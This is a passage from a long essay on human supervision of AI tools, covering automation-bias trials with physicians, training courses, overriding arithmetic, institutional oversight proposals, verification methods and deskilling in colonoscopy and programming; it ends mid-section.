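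Time pressure doesn't seem to be the main reason. The physicians had over 12 minutes per case, while some of the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had ten seconds per image. The physicians were also free to ignore the AI. The result suggests that warning experts about AI errors and giving them enough time won't reliably make them catch those errors.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. It also doesn't show how the physicians would react to a tool that is wrong in one case out of fifty, which is closer to the error rate many supervisors face.

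### Changing the screen

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested whether changing what trained physicians saw would help them. All 72 participants could read advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation.

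In the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences describes how the light was meant to work. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three are 100% confident, and orange otherwise. For example, if ChatGPT is right 85% of the time and the models give ratings of 90%, 75% and 60%, the average is 75% and the physician sees a red light.

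The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since both groups had training and the researchers chose at random who saw the cues, the cues almost certainly caused the difference. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. I'd guess the light did more, because it varies from case to case and can point to a particular error, while a general figure mostly affects how suspicious physicians are overall.

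The light may work less well in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 was judging text it wouldn't have written. A model may well be confident in its own mistakes, and models from different companies can have the same gaps in knowledge. A fairer test would use mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own.

Separate results for sound and flawed advice would also help. A red light on good advice could lead a physician to reject it, and the overall gain of 7.6 points could hide such a loss. A hospital that installs a traffic light is adding a second AI system, and someone needs to check that system's error rates too.

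### What an untrained group would show

None of these three trials had a group without training. The GPT-4o trial required at least ten hours of training for every participant, according to its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025). The two groups differed only in whether they could use the model, so the gain of 27.5 points is the effect of giving GPT-4o to trained physicians, not the effect of training them.

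The same goes for the trial with flawed advice, whose registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), also planned training for both groups. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course prevented half the loss. If they would have lost 14 points, the course did nothing against automation bias, and if they would have lost only 7, it made the physicians too trusting. The trial's results are consistent with all three possibilities. They show that a good deal of automation bias remains after 20 hours of training, but not that training is useless.

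Finding out whether training reduces the loss would take a larger trial. With 44 physicians, the researchers measured the loss to within about 6 points either way. Comparing the losses of trained and untrained physicians is harder, because both measurements have a margin of error. If the results varied as much as they did in Lahore, a trial would need about 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting that a course cut the loss from 14 points to 7.

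### The comparison with untrained American physicians

An older trial is an imperfect substitute for the missing group. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 but were given no training in how to prompt it. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for physicians with only the usual sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

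So untrained physicians gained about 2 points from AI, and trained physicians in Lahore gained 27.5. Some researchers have drawn the obvious conclusion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, suggests that the benefits may be stronger when physicians also get AI literacy training. But a closer look at the scores makes this much less convincing:

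| | American physicians, untrained (medians) | Pakistani physicians, trained (means) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 74% | 43% |
| With AI | 76% | 71% |
| AI alone | 92% | about 83% |

The physicians who used AI got similar scores in both trials. Nearly all the difference in gains comes from the groups without AI, where the Americans scored 31 points higher. Training in AI can't explain that gap, since neither of those groups used AI.

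The best argument for training is that the Lahore physicians closed about 70% of the gap between their score without AI and the AI's own score, while the Americans closed about 11%. But the Lahore physicians would have scored 43% on their own, compared with 74% for the Americans, so they had more reason to follow a good model. They might have followed it just as often without a course.

The trials also used different models and took place more than a year apart, which gave physicians more time to get used to chatbots before the later trial. Of the 50 Americans, 14 had used a chatbot at most once. Any of these differences could account for part of the result.

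"Training in AI" also covers at least two skills, and a supervisor needs both to get good answers from a model and to notice bad ones. *Tool to teammate*, a follow-up to the American trial, mentions weak prompting skills as a proposed explanation for the trial's disappointing result. But the Lahore physicians who saw flawed advice received ready-made recommendations, so prompting skills wouldn't have helped them much. Teaching people to use AI well may therefore raise their scores but leave them poor at catching its errors.

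### Short courses

In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026) tested a much shorter course on a much larger group. They gave 326 physicians from 39 countries a multiple-choice test, then a 90-minute recorded course, then a second test of similar difficulty. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6% to 59%.

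However, the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test. Qunaibi and colleagues accept that their design can't separate the effect of the course from that of the AI, though they think the AI alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. They cite the American trial in support, but this has all the problems of comparing trials. Only about a fifth of the eligible physicians who signed up completed the study, and those who did were probably keener on AI than most.

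The course told physicians to evaluate the AI's output and reasoning critically. Afterwards, they took longer per correct answer, which may mean that they checked more. But the proportion who believed that AI is right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripled. That belief may be accurate for GPT-4 on exam questions, but it would be dangerous if they applied it to a tool that does worse on their own patients. The study included no deliberately wrong advice to test whether they would trust such a tool too much.

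A little knowledge of AI could do harm. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign people their AI background, but it gives employers a reason to test the effect of a short course before sending everyone on it.

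### Intelligence analysts and generated images

The most encouraging result comes from a narrower task, telling real images from AI-generated ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 32 US government analysts, who judged 40 images, had 30 minutes of training from an expert, and then judged another 40. The analysts were practising a skill that supervisors need, spotting the typical faults in an AI's output, though they weren't supervising an AI system.

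The expert showed the analysts 50 generated images and 7 real ones, and pointed out faults such as impossible hands, waxy skin, garbled text and shadows that don't match the light. The real pictures contained ordinary flaws, such as traces of file compression, so they would learn that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 points from a baseline of 72%, mainly because analysts stopped mistaking real pictures for fakes. Their own figures point to a smaller gain. Half the analysts saw picture set A before the training and set B after it, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. This lets us compare accuracy on the same pictures:

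| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

Accuracy on each set rose by 5 or 6 points. The analysts who started with set A improved by 1 point (from 72% to 73%) and those who started with set B improved by 10 (from 68% to 78%). The figure of 9 is the difference between those two improvements, and it mostly reflects that set B was harder. When calculated on the same pictures, accuracy rose by about 8 points for generated images and 3 for real ones, which is the reverse of the paper's account.

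Still, the training seems to have worked. In a separate analysis in the paper, which averages over both orders, analysts got better at telling fake images from real ones, with only a small and uncertain shift towards calling everything fake. The share of fakes they caught (*H*) rose from about 78% to 86%, and the share of real pictures they wrongly flagged (*F*) fell from about 36% to 33%.

The drop in false alarms may matter more in practice. If 50 pictures in 1,000 are fake, the trained analysts would catch 4 more of them and wrongly flag about 28 fewer real ones. They would still flag more than 300 real pictures, so even a good half-hour of training leaves a lot of unnecessary work.

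Kamali and colleagues describe earlier training that had a worse side effect. It improved the detection of fake faces by almost 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5. They also cite a study in which written checklists without examples or feedback brought no significant improvement.

Analysts with no experience in digital forensics gained about 9 points, and those with more than a year of it gained 2. With roughly ten people in each group, the difference could be chance, but experienced analysts may also have already known most of what the expert taught. The analysts took the second test straight after the training, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered a month later, or whether knowing the same faults will help them with images from newer models.

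### Testing whether a course has worked

Kamali and colleagues could measure progress because they knew which pictures were real. A general quiz on AI would be easier for many employers to give, but it can miss what staff have learned.

Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) taught AI to two groups of 13 people on a US Navy robotics programme and reported the results in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*. The course's six modules covered subjects such as data quality and how to find out why a system is failing. Quizzes after each module showed clear progress, but scores on a general AI literacy test didn't rise significantly in either group.

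The researchers mostly blame the test. One question in the original version asked which of four research fields is part of AI. An operator deciding whether to trust a robot doesn't need to know that. Other questions were out of date, including one that assumed people were better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. On the revised version, the trainees did worse on questions about data after the course than before it. Bogart and colleagues attribute this to the course giving practice in handling data but not stressing the terminology.

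They also wrote questions based on situations at work. In one, a model predicts landing gear failures, and its developers compare the predictions with engineers' reports. Many reports say only "mechanical issue" or "general maintenance". The trainee has to realise that the model may struggle to learn from these inconsistent labels. An aircraft mechanic might realise this from knowing how engineers fill in forms, and a data scientist from knowing how vague labels affect a model.

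Scores on the workplace questions correlated more strongly with performance on two of three practical tasks than scores on the general test did. But only ten people had all the scores, so this is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.6 among ten people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The trainees also answered the workplace questions only after the course, so nobody knows how they would have done before it.

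I think the basic idea is right even so, because such questions are closer to a supervisor's work than a quiz about AI.

### Skill gained by using AI

Most people learn about AI by using it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and that users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

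The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does in response to one message. Users can trust Claude more and still pay attention, because someone who stops approving each step can watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong.

Part of the change may have little to do with supervision. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, and Anthropic points out that some users may be changing the settings to suit their preferences. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once they turn approvals off, they mainly have to interrupt to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise because they replace refusals, even if users catch no more mistakes than before.

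Users who interrupt an AI system more often don't necessarily supervise it better. Suppose 60 turns in every 1,000 need stopping. A new user interrupts 50 turns, and 30 of those interruptions are justified. An experienced user interrupts 90. If 50 of them are justified, experience has raised the share of bad turns caught from 50% to 83%, but has also added 20 needless interruptions. If only 30 are justified, the experienced user catches no more bad turns than the new one and wastes more time.

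The interruption rate is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to judge which is closer to the truth. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give Claude harder work, or because they want to add a detail. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. To find out whether practice makes people better supervisors, researchers would have to plant mistakes in an agent's work and record who stops it, and how often people stop it for no good reason.

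### Fluent users and visible failures

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked at whether people who are good at using AI notice more of its failures. They analysed about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, which users had agreed to make public in return for free access. AI models rated each user's fluency, meaning their skill in working with AI, and looked for signs of failure. The main results exclude two large batches of unusual conversations, leaving about 21,000.

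The most fluent users had failures in 64% of conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But their failures were far more often visible, meaning that something in the conversation showed the problem, such as the user objecting to an answer. When a failure is invisible, the user seems satisfied with an answer that is wrong or beside the point. The table converts the reported shares into rounded counts per 100 conversations.

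| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sign of failure | 76 | 36 |
| Visible failure | 3 | 38 |
| Both visible and invisible failures | 1 | 12 |
| Invisible failure only | 21 | 14 |

Fluent users had fewer conversations with only invisible failures. But if we include conversations with both visible and invisible failures, 26% of fluent users' conversations had at least one invisible failure, compared with about 21% for the least fluent users. So it isn't clear that fluent users overlooked less overall. Their tasks were much harder, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent, and harder tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. When Potts and Sudhof adjusted for complexity, length and subject, fluency was associated with more success and more visible failures.

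The model rated users as fluent partly because they pushed back, asked for changes and questioned answers, and these same behaviours make failures visible. Fluency and visible failures are therefore partly linked by definition, and the link doesn't show that teaching people to push back would help them find errors they now miss.

Potts and Sudhof also didn't measure how much users knew about the subject. A lawyer who objects to an invented precedent looks fluent in AI, although they caught it by knowing the law. Anthropic's earlier study of expertise in Claude Code rated people's grasp of the task but not their knowledge of AI. Neither study shows whether knowing the subject or knowing AI makes someone a better supervisor.

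The conversations do show that inexperienced users rarely challenge an AI. Fewer than 1% of the least fluent users' conversations had the back-and-forth style typical of the most fluent users. An employer can't count on these users to report a tool's failures, and a lack of complaints from them is poor evidence that the tool works.

### What a course should contain

A general introduction to AI may satisfy a legal duty to support AI literacy, but these results give little reason to think it will teach people to catch errors. The analysts improved after seeing dozens of examples with the faults pointed out. A course for radiologists should likewise use scans and outputs from the tool they will supervise, including the kinds of case it usually gets wrong. The 31% of cases in which the Lahore physicians beat GPT-4o would be especially useful for teaching anyone who uses that model, because they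 show where a physician can improve on its answers.

The examples should include plenty of correct outputs, so that people don't simply learn to object. Trainees should decide whether to accept each output, find out immediately whether they were right, and see separate scores for correcting wrong outputs and overturning correct ones.

People who supervise agents need practice on longer tasks. They could watch an agent work through a customer's complaint, with a mistake planted at one step, and decide when to stop the agent. An instructor can then ask what they noticed and when, which a count of interruptions wouldn't reveal. Prompting skills are also worth teaching to staff who mainly write prompts and use the answers, but in a separate part of the course with its own test.

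The course also has to change when the tool does. A new model may stop making the mistakes that people have learned to look for and start making others, just as the question about mathematical theorems went out of date. When an organisation replaces a model, it should collect new examples and retest its supervisors. It should also test them a few months after the course, since none of these studies shows how long the benefits last.

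Some of the training budget may be better spent on improving what supervisors see on screen. After twenty hours of teaching, physicians still performed much worse when given flawed advice, while a few on-screen cues helped physicians who already had training. An on-screen warning appears every time supervisors look at a case, so they don't have to rely on remembering a lesson at the end of a shift.

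An organisation can fill the gap in the Lahore trials itself. Qunaibi and colleagues thought that few people would take two long tests without the course as a reward. A hospital can avoid this problem by promising the course to everyone but choosing at random who takes it first. All the radiologists judge the same mixture of right and wrong AI suggestions before the first round of training, and a fresh mixture after it. If the trained radiologists correct more of the wrong suggestions without overturning more of the right ones, the hospital can train the rest. If not, it should change the course before the second group takes it.

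## Supervising an AI that outperforms its supervisor

Even a well-trained expert can be worse at a task than the AI they supervise. In the American trial and the first Lahore trial, OpenAI's models outscored the physicians who used them. Sceptics of human oversight think neither domain expertise nor AI expertise is enough in this situation.

In-Mind's example has an imaginary tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the questions are yes-or-no and the mistakes are independent, a doctor and the tool disagree in 26 of every 100 cases. The tool is right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8, and the doctor has to work out which 8 to insist on. If the tool improves to 99%, they disagree in about 21 cases, and the doctor is right in fewer than one of them. An AI specialist who knows no medicine would be no better at picking out those cases, because knowing that the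 tool fails in 1% of cases doesn't show which ones.

But a supervisor who performs worse than the AI can still contribute useful information. A doctor is more confident in some answers than in others, and may know something the tool doesn't, such as that the patient stopped taking a medicine last week. Experiments can test whether people use such advantages well enough to improve on the AI.

### How people and AI perform together

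*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The results depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that where people were better, human-AI combinations did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI was better, combinations did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, as the sceptics would predict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that combinations did worse than the better party in decision tasks but better in creating content. It also reports no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so newer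 AI might have ended the losses.

People working with generative AI still seem to do worse than the better of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

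The same three researchers wrote both reviews, so the new one isn't a fully independent confirmation of the earlier one. Only 54 experiments in the new review also tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight outliers reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

Professionals may do better than these averages. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task. Three experiments that gave domain experts realistic work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and four others with domain experts found none. In the new review, too, online workers gained less from AI than other people did. Still, wrong advice misled many of the radiologists and physicians in earlier sections.

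Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Their analysis can't show that the division of labour caused the better results, but it gives companies a reason to try giving people the parts they do better than the AI, instead of having them review everything it produces.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

Review reduces errors only if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor overturns, and *F* is the share of right outputs they overturn. As the AI improves, the supervisor has fewer errors to correct and slightly more right answers to overturn by mistake.

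Suppose a supervisor corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overturns 2% of right ones. Such a supervisor would be more careful than most people in the experiments so far. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs, again counting all errors as equally serious.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
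| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 160 | 960 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |

If the AI gets 1% of 10,000 outputs wrong, this supervisor more than doubles the number of errors. While still correcting 60% of the errors, the supervisor would reduce the total only if they overturned fewer than 60 of the 9,900 right outputs, or about 0.6%. Even a supervisor who corrected every error would increase the total if they overturned more than about 1% of the right outputs.

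For yes-or-no questions, the condition means that review helps exactly when more than half of the supervisor's overrides are right, because *pH* is the share of outputs rightly overridden and (1 − *p*)*F* is the share wrongly overridden. A hospital can therefore find out whether review reduces errors by having a panel re-examine only the overrides, which in the last row of the table means 258 cases instead of 10,000. The panel would learn nothing about the errors the supervisor missed, but it could tell the hospital whether to stop or change the review.

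Stopping review altogether would be risky, because *p* can change. If new scanners raise the tool's error rate from 1% to 20%, the supervisor who was adding 138 errors per 10,000 outputs starts removing 1,040. On these numbers, constant review is worthwhile only if more than about 12% of outputs come from periods with the higher error rate. A better approach would be to track the error rate on a sample of cases and have people review every case only when the rate rises. An AI specialist and the radiologists who label the sample would need to notice the rise quickly.

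### Why people correct and check

Employers can influence how often supervisors override an AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when this took extra effort. But the extra effort also made them overturn fewer right answers.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but that the researchers had written themselves. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them. Those who had to enter corrections were right slightly more often (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjusting for factors such as age and attitudes to AI.

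Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so missing more errors roughly cancelled out the benefit of overturning fewer right answers. If only 1% had been wrong, the same change in behaviour would have reduced the total number of errors. So when an AI is very reliable, it may be sensible to make people explain an override, even though this looks like discouraging oversight. The hospital should first check that the extra step doesn't stop people from reporting the most dangerous errors.

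The same caution applies to choosing sceptical supervisors. Participants with a low opinion of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer of its errors, but they also overturned more of its correct answers. This helps overall when more than half the suggestions are wrong, but it could easily do harm when only 1% are.

Participants' accuracy depended heavily on what they knew. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect, probably because it didn't give them the knowledge they lacked.

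*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. Some checked because they were responsible for the result or feared embarrassment. Others didn't check because the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking would use up the time they had hoped to save. A few had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew.

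These are people's own accounts, often about personal use, so they may not describe what staff do under time pressure. The most worrying answer, given by 11%, was that they check when something looks suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people may miss errors that are hard to spot. As AI improves, I expect more of the remaining errors to be hard to spot.

### Green's and Laux's institutional proposals

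Rules that require people to correct an AI may do more harm than good if people can't do so reliably. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight, as when a judge decides whether to follow an algorithm's advice on releasing a defendant before trial. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require. The policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because a person appears to be in control, and they let agencies and suppliers blame low-level staff for the algorithm's mistakes.

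Requiring human review can help keep a faulty algorithm in use while correcting few of its errors. For example, a benefits office's algorithm might wrongly reject 10% of valid claims. A new rule requires a caseworker to confirm every rejection, but the caseworkers are busy and correct only a tenth of the mistakes. The office still rejects 9% of valid claims, but can now tell applicants that a person made the decision. Without the rule, it might have had to fix the algorithm or stop using it. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, which makes this danger more plausible.

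Green proposes that agencies be required to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for a high-stakes decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

An algorithm may still be more accurate than people even when human oversight of it fails the test. If caseworkers alone would wrongly reject 15% of valid claims and the algorithm would wrongly reject fewer, banning it harms applicants. Green could reply that accuracy isn't all that matters, since a fixed rule can't respond to a claimant's unusual circumstances. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only if the person has the time and authority to consider those circumstances.

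Laux (2023) has the same doubts about supervisors, and in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* tries to design oversight that takes them into account. Democracies hold elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions because they don't assume that officials are competent and honest. Laux proposes similar protections for AI oversight: written justification, limited terms, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability in court, and transparency. The proposals are mainly for public bodies, but a company could use most of them.

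Laux also distinguishes between people who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, and those who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal boards. The doctor has to know medicine and how to work with the tool, while an auditor of the same tool may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. This supports using both domain and AI expertise, but in different roles and with neither as the only safeguard.

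Some of the principles conflict. Changing auditors regularly makes it harder for a supplier to win them over, but it also removes them just as they get to know the system. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence.

Collective decisions could reduce wrongful overrides. In the 1% case above, suppose a second supervisor has to confirm each of the 258 overrides. If the second supervisor is equally good and judges independently, the two correct 36 errors and overturn about 4 right outputs, so total errors fall from 100 to 68. But the second supervisor will often find the same cases confusing. If they still confirm those 36 corrections, they have to reject more than 82% of the first supervisor's wrongful overrides to keep total errors below 100.

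An organisation can also test its supervisors without warning. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which employers can use to monitor over-reliance on AI. A hospital could occasionally plant a wrong output, record who accepts it, and withdraw it before it affects a patient. It should also count how often staff override correct outputs over the same period, because staff who expect planted errors may start seeing errors that aren't there.

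### Checking work one could not have done

Suppose an AI makes the parts manufacturer's weekly schedule for 40 machines, and does it better than the company's planner could. The planner can't check the schedule by making their own and comparing the two, but there are other ways to find mistakes.

One approach is to ask the AI for its evidence and assumptions. *Supervising AI* (Neely, 2026) describes a consultant who spent five hours with Claude Code turning a method for mapping workflows into an agent. She couldn't have written the code and doesn't fully understand it. After Claude reported an error that they had both missed, she began to wonder how many others there were. She had Claude build a visual display of its work, and now asks why one workflow ranks above another or where an assumption came from. Neely compares this to questioning an expert witness about a conclusion instead of the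 method.

This takes domain expertise, because the consultant has to notice that a ranking is odd. It fails if the AI gives a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were no better at resisting a model that was always wrong than one that was always right. The planner should therefore ask for facts they can check without the AI. If the schedule delays an order because steel will arrive late, the planner can phone the supplier to check.

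Splitting the work into parts can make checking much easier. Finding a good schedule for 40 machines is hard, but a simple program can check that no machine has two jobs at once and that every order finishes on time. The planner supplies the rules and an engineer writes the checks. These checks miss any rule that nobody thought to include, such as a machine having to cool for four hours between jobs. They also can't show that the schedule is the best possible. In work such as a marketing plan, the parts may each look sensible but contradict one another, so someone also has to read the whole.

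The company can also test the AI on cases with known answers, such as weeks when a machine broke down and the planner later worked out what should have happened. It needs domain expertise to choose realistic cases and AI expertise to make sure that the AI hasn't already seen the answers. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 random cases in a row without a mistake. Past cases are weak evidence of how the AI will handle a new product or a machine the factory has just bought.

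Sampling for deep review means checking a few outputs thoroughly when there are too many to check them all that way. Vaccaro and colleagues did this with their own AI agents, checking 30 papers at each of three stages: screening summaries, reading full papers and extracting results. An AI model from another company also checked 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data it checked.

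Samples this small can miss many errors. The screening agent rejected about 13,000 records. If 1% of those rejections were wrong, the review lost about 130 papers that deserved a full reading, yet a random sample of 30 rejected records would include none of them about three-quarters of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and want larger independent audits. As with the Lahore traffic light, models from different companies may also make the same mistakes. Deep review requires subject experts, and a statistician to decide how many cases they need to review and which kinds to sample more heavily.

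Supervisors can judge an AI by tracking outcomes even when nobody understands how it reached its answer. If the share of late orders falls from 12% to 7% after the AI takes over scheduling, that is evidence in its favour. But orders may have been simpler that year, so the company needs a fair comparison, such as using the AI's schedule in randomly chosen weeks. Designing that comparison takes statistical skill, and the planner has to define a good outcome. If the company counts only late orders, a schedule that skips maintenance to deliver on time will look excellent until the machines fail. In science, an experiment can sometimes settle a question sooner, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends deciding when to use one to choose between competing conclusions.

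### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has the most reliable way to check work that the supervisors could not have produced themselves. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, even if no person can understand the argument. If the question is only whether the steps are valid, *H* is practically 100% and *F* is practically zero.

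People still have to judge whether the AI proved the right statement. Twin primes are prime numbers that differ by two, such as 3 and 5. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number, there is a pair of twin primes above it. A small logical error in the formal version could change this to say only that there is some number with a pair of twin primes above it. The pair 3 and 5 is enough to prove that, and the program would accept the proof.

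To catch this mistake, someone has to know the mathematics and be able to read the formal language. They also have to check the definitions and make sure the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This is usually far less work than following the proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof thousands.

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets its specification. A payroll program with such a proof could still underpay the part-time staff who joined before 2015 if nobody included their holiday rule in the specification. Much office work, such as writing an apology to a customer whose order is late, has no specification precise enough for a proof.

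## Keeping the expertise that supervision depends on

Apart from formal proofs, most ways of checking an AI depend on people who know the work. The planner who questions a schedule and the radiologist who labels a sample of scans both learned their jobs by doing them. If AI takes over those jobs, these experts may lose their skills and their successors may never acquire them. Researchers call both problems deskilling.

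### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that people lose when the machine does the work. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may do no better than a beginner. The machine also tends to hand over control when something unusual has happened, and handling that takes more skill than normal operation.

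Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over in an emergency can't do that.

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. A hospital could be in the same position if its best supervisors of AI are radiologists who trained without it. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

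### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

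This wasn't a randomised trial, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were likely to have adenomas, the detection rate without AI would fall even if nobody had lost any skill. The drop persisted after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could account only for factors the researchers had recorded.

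A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
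| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group seems to have kept part of its gain, but the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared in the statistical model. Three of the group's seven members also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss could therefore be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the tool, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

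For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely, but that estimate is also uncertain (0.53 to 0.89), and the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

Learning with AI may even help trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. But they studied only six endoscopists, using existing records.

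### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people fail to learn a skill when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

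The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

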